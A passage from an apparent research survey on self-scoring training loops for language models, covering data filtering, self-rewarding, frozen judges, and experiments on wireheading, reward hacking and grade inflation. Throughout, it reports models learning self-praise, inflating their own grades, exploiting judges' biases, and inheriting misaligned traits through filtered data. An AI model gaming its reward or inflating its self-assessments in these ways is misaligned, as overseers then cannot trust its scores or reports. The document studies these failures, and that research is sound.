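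*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes how the company Atla chose its cut-offs by experiment. Atla was building an 8-billion-parameter judge from 16 public datasets, and used an existing reward model to score the four largest. For each of these four, it trained models on that dataset alone with different cut-offs and kept the cut-off that worked best. It also trained judges on filtered samples and on random samples of the same size, for example 20,000 examples of each, and compared them on held-out human preferences and scores.

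Filtering greatly improved some datasets and did much less for others. A cut-off that works on one dataset may therefore be useless on another, even with the same scorer. Testing each dataset separately doesn't show how the filtered datasets interact when combined, and trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that the best result was due to chance. Atla could reduce the risk of a chance result by checking its final choice on data not used to choose the cut-offs.

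Researchers can also filter prompts instead of responses, as in Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which Yu, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025. A model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the lowest score becomes the prompt's score. The idea is that a vague or impossible prompt tends to produce at least one very poor response. The Moon prompt would score 1.2, because of its off-topic list of phases, and would probably be discarded even though another response scored 4.6. A prompt whose four responses all scored about 3 would rank higher.

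RIP originally applied one cut-off to all prompts. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) noticed that this changed the mix of topics, because reward scores are higher for some topics than others.

They solved this by comparing each prompt only with similar ones. They took pairs of example prompts on the same topic, had a model write 32 new prompts from each pair, and kept the one with the best RIP score. Every pair contributed exactly one prompt, so filtering could not change the mix of topics, although it could still change the kinds of prompt within each topic. This best-of-32 selection moves the data by up to 2.50 nats, about as far as the strictest backtranslation cut-off does.

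### How much filtering improved the trained models

Yu and colleagues measured the benefit of several filters for generated mathematics and science questions. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote each question and a worked answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the corresponding base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rewarding it for reaching Qwen3-4B's answers. Before training, the base model's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.1%.

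| Filter | Examples kept | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| At least half of several new answers agree | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| RIP score in the top half | 2,419 | 56.2% |
| The original answer matches the majority of new answers | 2,926 | 57.2% |

Every filter improved accuracy while reducing the amount of data. When Yu and colleagues cut all the sets to 893 examples, the filtered sets still scored 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than the unfiltered one. The best filter compares an answer produced while writing the question with one produced from the finished question alone. A mismatch suggests that the question is flawed or too difficult, or that the original answer is wrong.

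The source of the answers mattered much more than the filter. In a variant where Qwen3-4B wrote questions without solving them, training on answers it gave later produced 53.4% accuracy. When Qwen3-4B-Base, the model being trained, supplied the answers, accuracy was 42.5%. Filtering added 2.1 to 3.1 points in the first case and 1.1 to 2.1 in the second. With simpler methods of writing questions, and the base model supplying the answers, filtering changed the results by between −0.7 and +0.8 points, which could easily be noise.

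For open-ended instructions, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and averaged its win rates on two benchmarks, each with two GPT-4 judges. RIP filtering raised the average from 46.8 to 50.7 for prompts written by people, and from 47.4 to 49.1 for prompts from an older generation method. For prompts from their own method, the average rose from 53.9 to 54.7, although the filtered model did slightly worse on one benchmark with both judges. Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering helps human prompts most because those are noisier.

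The same reward model scored the prompts for RIP and chose the preference pairs, so any bias it had would affect both steps. Yu and colleagues corrected for one known bias, the preference for long responses, by combining each reward score with the response's length so that the shorter of two similarly scored responses ranked higher.

*FineInstructions* is a more recent and much larger test. Its pipeline turns web documents into instructions and answers, copying at least 80% of each answer from the document. The researchers trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on data derived from two collections of documents, with and without the judge's cut-off of 4.

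| Measure | Smaller collection, no filter | Smaller collection, filtered | Larger collection, no filter | Larger collection, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, standard questions | 30.1% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy, hard questions | 20.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Judge's grade out of 10 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Wins against each other | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 61.4% |

The smaller collection contained about 23 billion tokens and the larger one about 300 billion. Filtering made little consistent difference to accuracy on questions with reference answers. It raised the judge's grades on both collections. In direct comparisons, filtering won clearly on the larger collection but lost narrowly on the smaller one. The filter may mainly have made answers more like those that language-model judges rate highly, although it could also have improved qualities that the accuracy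 tests don't measure.

The experiment compared one cut-off with no cut-off, so it can't show whether a stricter one would have been better. It also didn't measure how much variety the filter removed. A full test of the trade-off between strictness and variety would compare several cut-offs while holding the amount of data and the mix of topics constant. Otherwise, a stricter cut-off could look worse because it left too little data, or better because it favoured topics that are common in the benchmark.

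### What a content filter cannot detect

All these filters score what an example contains or how likely its wording is. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that training data can also pass on traits with no visible connection to its content. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that did not follow a strict numerical format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The fine-tuned copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for the original model.

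Harmful traits spread this way too. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary models.

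In the experiment closest to ordinary filtering, Cloud and colleagues filtered written solutions to mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers and had a judge remove any that seemed misaligned. The model trained on the remaining solutions still became misaligned. Prompted models couldn't reliably identify the trait from the data, so a stricter cut-off on the same kind of score would probably not have helped.

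The effect depends on the generator and the trained model starting from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the generator is a slightly modified copy of the trained model's starting point, a small enough training step on the generator's outputs cannot move the trained model away from the generator, whatever the outputs are about. Traits generally did not pass between models with different starting points, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point.

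Using an unrelated scorer would therefore not solve this problem, which depends on how the generator and the trained model are related. In a simple loop, where a model trains on its own latest outputs, the generator has no separate traits to pass on. The risk is greater when developers restart from an earlier copy of the model in each round, as Dong and colleagues did. A trait that emerged in a later generator could then return through the data, even if the developers discarded that generator's parameters.

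Cloud and colleagues did not test this kind of loop. Their generators had one strong, deliberately introduced trait, and the training data was much narrower than a normal mixture. With an open model from the Qwen family, only some animal preferences transferred. It is not known which traits spread or how much unrelated data would dilute them.

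## Self-scoring loops on open-ended instructions

Requests for advice, explanations or stories have no answer key, so a loop that trains on them relies entirely on its scorer to judge which responses are good. If the scorer is also the model being trained, better judgment can lead to better data, but a flaw in its judgment can spread through everything it writes, and experiments have produced both outcomes.

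### The self-rewarding experiment

Yuan and colleagues ran the founding experiment on Llama 2 70B, an open base model. They first fine-tuned it on the 3,200 human-written examples mentioned earlier and on 1,630 examples of grading. The grading examples came from prompts with several human-written answers that people had ranked. A model trained only on the 3,200 examples graded each answer with a short justification and a score out of 5, and the team kept the gradings that agreed with the human ranking. They also dropped some gradings with a score of 4, because it was the most common score.

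The result was a first model, M1. Each later round had four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model graded every answer three times, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the grades.
4. They paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one, skipped prompts where the two grades were equal, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

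M1's answers and grades supplied 3,964 pairs, which produced M2. M2's supplied 6,942 pairs, which produced M3.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
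| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Science questions (ARC Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the win rates in the first row. M3's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.2%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%).

The second row is more surprising because the loop's own data contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a kind of instruction, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. But the effect was small. Before training on any grading examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Training on the grading examples added 13.6 points and the two rounds of self-scoring added 3.0, so human rankings account for about four-fifths of the improvement. The share of answers scored 5 that were people's first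 choice rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%.

The human rankings also helped the loop produce enough training data. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give typically clustered at 4. If all four answers get a 4, there is no pair to train on. From the same number of prompts, this version produced only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. It still improved on the model that had not been through the loop, but it fell far behind the main version.

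Win rates rose in most categories of request but not in mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. M3 scored lower than M1 on seven of nine standard benchmarks, by 1.7 to 5.8 points. They point out that the training prompts had little to do with these benchmarks, and that several of the benchmarks only test to which of a few fixed completions the model assigns the highest probability. That test format doesn't explain the drops in school mathematics and factual questions, where the model has to write an answer.

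The models' output also showed a small sign of drift. In a check of 30 cases, all three models could still write new prompts from examples, but M2 and M3 tended to then start answering them.

### What GPT-4 and 50 prompts can establish

In direct comparisons on 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 in 11.7%. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed, the result counted as a tie. These margins are too wide to be noise. GPT-4 took no part in scoring the training data, so they also don't come from a model grading its own work.

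The later answers won more often when GPT-4 judged them, but this doesn't show that they were better. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and language-model judges tend to score longer answers higher. If the self-judge and GPT-4 both have this bias, the loop could raise the win rate simply by training the model to write more. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not adjust the win rates for length.

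The researchers also compared answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. For each of 50 prompts, three researchers compared answers from M1, M2 and M3 with those from the model that had not been through the loop, and they took the majority verdict. Later models had a larger advantage over that model, in line with GPT-4's verdicts.

Fifty prompts are enough to confirm a large difference. If people had agreed exactly with GPT-4, M3 would have won about 31 comparisons with the starting model and lost 5, a result chance would almost never produce. But M2 would have won about 25 and lost 7, and chance could easily produce the difference between 31 wins and 25. The human check therefore supports the claim that the loop helped, but provides little evidence about whether the second round added anything to the first. The judges had also designed the method, and could often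 have recognized M3's answers by their length.

Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2, another developer's model, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the trained model's answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint. This outside check may have prevented some reward hacking.

The method's appeal is that the scorer improves along with the model, but Yuan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of that improvement. They ran no comparison in which M1 remained the judge in both rounds. M2's agreement with people was only 1.7 points higher than M1's, so a frozen M1 might have produced nearly the same M3. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three models and expect the improvement to level off in practice.

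### Repairs to the self-judge

The original loop trains the model to write answers but not to grade them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role to fix this. The model writes answers, grades them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments. The better and worse judgments form preference pairs, so each round trains the model to grade as well as to answer.

This method started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used no further human feedback, and beat both the starting model and the original self-rewarding loop on three automatic benchmarks. The model's grades also agreed more closely with those given by people and by GPT-4. The comparison with people is more useful because it tests the judging directly and does not depend on a language model's judgments.

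The method also needed a new technique for controlling length. Without it, answers grew explosively, which suggests that the growth from M1 to M3 was a failure of the loop and not just a side effect of more thorough answers. The meta-judge did not remove the need for this control. It is the same model in another role, so if the judge scores long answers higher, the meta-judge is likely to rate gradings that favor long answers higher too.

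Other fixes address unreliable preference pairs. When two answers are about equally good, the loop still labels one as better, and DPO trains on that label as if it were certain. *CREAM* (2025) compares the current model's ranking of the answers with that of the previous round's model, and treats the preferences as less certain during training when the two rankings disagree.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) looks for disagreement between two scores from the same model. The first comes from prompting the model as a judge. The second is the amount by which DPO training has raised a response's probability, β log g in the earlier notation. The two scores often rank the same answers differently. The method trains them to agree and relies on pairs that both rank the same way.

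Consistency checks of this kind, like averaging several grades, can't filter out an error that every version of the scorer makes. If M1, M2 and the hidden score all rank response C, the fluent but false account of the Moon, above response A, the pair looks perfectly reliable. Training two scorers to agree may even make such errors harder to spot, because it removes disagreements that could have revealed them.

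*URPO* (2026) trains one model both to answer and to judge, in a single reinforcement learning run on a mixture of open-ended instructions, labelled preference pairs and problems with checkable answers. The model supplies the reward only for the open-ended instructions, and training on the labels keeps correcting its judgment. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this scored a few points higher than training with a separate reward model. The labels should slow any drift in the scorer, but only for the kinds of judgment they cover. Because they bring in outside information, the design doesn't test whether a model can improve on open-ended tasks using only its own judgment.

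### When the grade itself earns the reward

Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is supposed to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested the most direct form, in which a model grades its own answer and receives that grade as its reward.

Suppose a model's reward is the grade it gives its own answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and honest grading earns an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1. A model that always writes a grade of 1 earns at least 1 − r more in expectation at every step, regardless of the quality of its answers. The best policy under this reward is therefore to give the top grade every time. Africa and Ting prove this for a general class of decision problems, but their proof doesn't show whether training will find that policy.

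To find out, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. They scored the summaries by word overlap with a reference. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three rewards:

- the true score, with no self-grade
- the true score, with a self-grade that had no effect
- the self-grade

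The second and third versions used the same grading prompt and differed only in whether the grade counted, so comparing them isolates the effect of rewarding the grade.

On summaries, when Llama's grade was the reward, the grade climbed to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. When the true score was the reward, the true score reached about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the true score was.

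More than half of the inflation on summaries therefore appeared even without an incentive to inflate scores. Africa and Ting call this overconfidence, but some of it may arise because the model's grades and the word-overlap scores are on different scales. A decent summary can share few words with the reference, so a model that grades it 0.7 could be judging its quality fairly. The remaining 0.37 is better evidence for wireheading, because the scale was the same in both versions.

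Inflation was smaller on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the model's own grade counted as its reward, and close to zero or negative when it did not. Llama mostly abandoned its tasks once it could reward itself, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may pursue both sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add single digits, and nothing in the training discouraged correct answers.

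Africa and Ting's training adjusted the probability of the words in the grade as well as those in the answer, so it directly reinforced writing a high number. In the self-rewarding loop, Yuan and colleagues trained only on the answers. Their use of preference pairs gives further protection, because adding one point to every grade does not change which answers rank highest and lowest. A fixed cut-off lacks this protection. If a model comes to grade everything at 4.5, a cut-off of 4 accepts every answer, and the filter stops working without any visible fall in score.

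Even a pair-based loop has a limit, because grades can't keep rising on a five-point scale. Once grades bunch at the top, responses tie instead of forming pairs to train on, as happened when Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples. The loop then runs out of training data before it can do much harm.

### Sixty runs with self-chosen rewards

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed almost everything that kept the scoring standard fixed. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The 2,400 prompts were mostly about the model itself, including questions about its welfare and AI risk, along with moral dilemmas.

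After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give, without supplying any criteria, and used that number as the answer's reward. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong also told the model in the question that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models that behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, others wrote of bliss or love for the universe, one gave answers loyal to a political party, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained models claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to a guardian angel of China.

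Unlike Africa and Ting, Zhong rewarded the rating only for being valid, not for being high, so training did not directly teach the model to write a 9. Training could still favour answers that led to a high rating. One model learned to say in its answer that the draft was complete and deserved full marks. The model reads its answer before rating it, so both the answer's quality and its self-praise can influence the rating.

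The spread of outcomes resembles Ding's theory, in which a small chance imbalance grows until it settles many questions at once. GRPO rewards differences within a group of 16 answers. Without criteria for what makes an answer better, chance in early sampling could determine which differences counted. Each run then trained the scorer on whatever it had just rewarded.

This account is plausible, but the project does not test it. Zhong calls it a toy project and did not vary most of the design choices. No run used a frozen copy of the model as the scorer, so it is unclear how much of the divergence came from the changing standard and how much from the vague question. The claims of feelings and consciousness also need careful interpretation, because many of the trained models said yes to almost any question.

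### A frozen copy as the judge

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, also had a model judge its own writing but froze the judge at the start, so its standard could not drift. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-4B to write short stories.

The first experiment measured the generation-verification gap for stories. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair, and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to ordinary ones even when the model had written only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

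For a choice between two stories, the gap has a simple form:

Gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average absolute difference in quality between two of the model's stories. The other factor, ν, is the judge's chance of picking the better story, with more weight on pairs that differ more, minus one half. Suppose half of a model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and half have 0.4. Two stories differ by 0.4 half of the time, so μ is 0.2. If the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, ν is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05.

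Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealized training step changes average quality in proportion to this gap, so a positive gap before training guarantees improvement only for the first such step. The loop can later stall because the stories have become equally good or bad, which makes μ zero, or because the judge can no longer tell them apart, which makes ν zero. If training produces stories that the judge overrates, ν can turn negative. If the judge picks the better story only 40% of the time, the gap in the example becomes −0.02, and further training makes the stories worse.

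The failure appeared when the judge gave each story a single score against a complete rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the starting model's stories did not consistently improve. The trained model's writing became more repetitive and less varied, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. In the one example that Motwani and colleagues print, the opening sentence breaks off into a string of symbols where a length of time should be. They don't report how often this happened or why the judge did not mark it down.

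These artifacts appeared because training led the model to write stories that the judge scored incorrectly, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with separate reward models. The judge was fixed throughout, so the artifacts can't have come from it becoming more lenient.

Motwani and colleagues had the judge compare stories in pairs instead of scoring them. Each story's reward was the share of the other seven in its group that it beat, so the average reward in a group is always one half and can't rise over time. They also introduced their rubric's 13 criteria one every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. They chose 100 steps after training models on single criteria. Those models kept improving on their criterion, but their stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

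| How the frozen judge scored stories | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Single scores, whole rubric at once | 57.5% |
| Single scores, criteria introduced in stages | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons, whole rubric at once | 69.6% |
| Pairwise comparisons, criteria introduced in stages | 73.9% |

GPT-5.2 judged these comparisons. For stories, most of the gain came from comparing them in pairs. Staging the criteria mattered more on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Staged criteria with single scores raised results there by 13.4%, compared with 8.3% for the whole rubric and 14.6% for staged criteria with paired comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists side effects, are easier to score one answer at a time.

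The human evidence is much stronger than Yuan and colleagues'. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. The automatic judges also preferred the trained model's stories, but not on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus chose them in 59.2% of comparisons, yet gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the starting model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

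A model can thus improve for more than 1,000 steps when a frozen copy of itself provides the reward. The researchers wrote the criteria, so the judge only had to decide which of two stories had a more coherent plot or more natural dialogue. Zhong's model also had to decide what makes a story good.

### The same tests with separate scorers

Experiments with a separate scoring model show which failures occur without self-scoring. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps, once on clinical counselling and once on creative writing. A fixed reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the reward for each task.

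In both tasks the reward kept rising while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the web forum where the story prompts originated rose from 1% to 59%.

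Their remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller judge checks every response against all the current penalties. The reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

and a penalty lapses when sampled responses no longer trigger it.

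| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and greatly reduced the later fall, but did not eliminate it. Language models graded both benchmarks, and the model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling test. A different judge, Kimi-K3, ranked the two versions in the same order.

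Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They used the habits they had found to make about 15,000 new preference pairs, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and fitted a new reward model. Training against it led to the same rise and fall, mostly with different habits. The new model's accuracy on a fixed test was 78.6%, almost identical to the old one's 78.5%. Correcting known errors did not prevent others from being exploited during training, which suggests that fixing a judge once may not be enough to make it reliable in a loop.

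A model can learn to praise its own answers even when a separate model judges them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one known bias at a time. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 when a second judge found a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or praise for the answer. The judges had 27 billion parameters, and the model in training had 4 billion. Because the ordinary score and the bonus were separate, Wang and colleagues could see when training began to optimize for the bonus.

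A bonus for a particular feature of the answers, such as self-praise, came to dominate training in six of eight settings. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On instruction-following tasks, the bonus for particular words became dominant at about step 116, and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in others, so training for quality also made them more common. Self-praise appeared less often in successful answers and took longer to spread.

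Short tests can miss reward hacking that starts late. If this run had been stopped after 400 steps, there would have been no sign of a problem with a judge that rewarded self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two settings without reward hacking might also have developed it with more training.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) raises a problem that is more awkward because it affects the evidence as well as the training. A stronger reference judge gave higher ratings to models trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict than to models trained with non-reasoning judges. This is the opposite of what Raychev and colleagues found. The advantage depended on training the judges on the reference judge's reasoning and letting them reason at length.

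With enough training, however, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns of text that misled stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A high rating from a strong outside judge may therefore partly reflect reward hacking, even if that judge wasn't used in training. This makes GPT-4's win rates weaker evidence for the self-rewarding loop and gives more weight to human comparisons, such as those of the 500 pairs of stories.

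### Which failures require self-scoring

Stock phrases, repetition, growing length and a gap between reward and quality appeared even when frozen reward models or outside judges did the scoring, so replacing a self-judge with another learned scorer would not prevent them. Self-scoring could make them worse, since a model may prefer its own text or repeat its own mistakes when it grades, but the open-ended experiments do not measure how much.

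Direct grade inflation can happen only if the model controls its own grade and training reinforces the text of that grade. A developer can prevent this and still use self-scoring by training only on the answers or by keeping the grader frozen. Meta-Rewarding is a middle case because it trains the gradings, but rewards them for winning a meta-judge's comparisons with other gradings rather than for being high. An inflated grade is therefore reinforced only if the meta-judge picks it.

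The scoring standard can drift only if the scorer changes. This drift is not always harmful, since the judge of Yuan and colleagues agreed slightly more with people after each round. Zhong's runs are the clearest candidate for harmful drift, but a frozen scorer given an equally vague question might have failed too. Separating these causes would require training the same model on the same prompts with three judges: its current self, a frozen copy, and an outside model that agrees with people equally often. None of these experiments did this, and the two loops that Dong and colleagues compared appear to have differed in their earlier training as well as in their judges.

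## Self-scoring loops on tasks with known correct answers

When a task has a known correct answer, researchers can let a model grade itself and still measure its accuracy, because a program can check every final answer against a hidden answer key. If the self-judge accepts more answers while accuracy stays the same, the difference is reward hacking. On open-ended tasks, researchers had to use people or outside judges to determine whether higher scores meant better answers, and outside judges may have the same weaknesses as the self-judge.

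### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-scoring loop on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, using Qwen3-4B as both generator and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then graded every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and those graded 0.5 or higher counted as accepted. Zhou trained the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question.

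On the 1,319 test questions, the model, acting as its own judge, accepted 71.6% of its answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Qwen3-4B solves most GSM8K problems when it can reason first. Zhou deliberately lowered its accuracy by disabling its reasoning mode and requiring a fixed format with only a final answer and a short trace. The model then gave many wrong answers, which would expose any weakness in the judge.

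Zhou had a frozen copy of the starting model grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. Since this judge had not become more lenient, the rise in acceptance must have come from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted from before, and they were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

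In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then moved by less than one percentage point, so DPO alone does not explain the inflation. Even with perfect scoring, accuracy rose by only 3 points, so two short rounds with reasoning turned off left little room for any scorer to improve the model. This limits what the flat accuracy in the main experiment can show.

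### The arithmetic of the gap

If a is again the model's accuracy, and φ and ψ the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, the share it accepts overall is

aφ + (1 − a)ψ

Subtracting a gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a)ψ − a(1 − φ)

This equals (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate, where the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

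Before training, a was 0.209, ψ was 0.651 and φ was 0.964, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507. After training it was 0.735, so about 70% of the gap existed before the loop began. Under the theorem of Feng and colleagues, a filter with these starting values of ψ and φ fails once more than 60% of the answers are wrong, and 79% were wrong before training. The theorem covers training on filtered answers, not on preference pairs, but it suggests that testing the judge beforehand would have revealed the risk.

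Because ψ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. No experiment could disprove this bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable, because it only restates that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. Experiments can measure how close the gap comes to the bound, and Zhou's results vary widely.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
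|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

With reasoning on, the gap was only about 0.09, in a single run on a variant of GSM8K. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. On these figures, about one accepted answer in ten would be wrong, compared with nearly four in five when reasoning was off. The headline result therefore comes from a model working far below its ability. It applies best to problems near the limit of a model's ability, where accuracy is low even when the model is unrestricted.

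### Other judges accept the same answers

If the model had learned to exploit quirks of its own judging, an unrelated judge should have caught the errors. Zhou had four other models grade the wrong answers from the run with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
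| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although only the self-judge had supplied the reward. A panel of judges from three model families, which all had to agree, accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and 65% on average across three runs.

The panel failed mainly because each judge was too lenient on its own. Zhou attributes the failure to a blind spot that the judges share. Their errors did overlap, but three judges with these error rates and fully independent errors would still all accept 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 of the wrong answers, or about 48%, so overlap explains only a small part of the 55%. The better evidence for a shared blind spot is that training against one judge raised the error rates of all the others.

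Training against the panel did not help either. Accuracy did not change, while the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used to compute the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Whether the loop fails in this way can depend on the random seed. Zhou ran it five times with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, changing only the seed. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise. The share of answers that hit the length limit also rose in the three inflated runs, from 14% to at least 40%, whereas Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter. A filter that removed long answers would therefore have caught Gemma's errors but missed Qwen's.

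### Having the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the response, to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted a response as accepted only if the answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions.

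The judge-as-solver model of Chen and colleagues accounts for the low figure, because it implies that a judge that solves the questions itself can't have a false-positive rate higher than its own error rate on them. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so the limit is about 7%. The judge that Zhou had only told to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times that limit, so it can't have been relying on an independent solution. Seeing a finished answer apparently made it more likely to agree.

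However, the remedy relied on a large gap in accuracy between the model's two roles. Qwen3-4B was right 20% of the time as a generator with its reasoning turned off and 93% of the time as a judge, so comparing answers with the judge's own was close to comparing them with an answer key. In an ordinary loop, the generator can reason too, and most of the questions it gets wrong are ones the same model would also get wrong as a judge.

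Zhou's experiment on programming problems is closer to that situation. Qwen3-1.7B, free to reason at length, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them without any training. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between its acceptance rate and the share that passed hidden tests grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.588 for the best of 16. The share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

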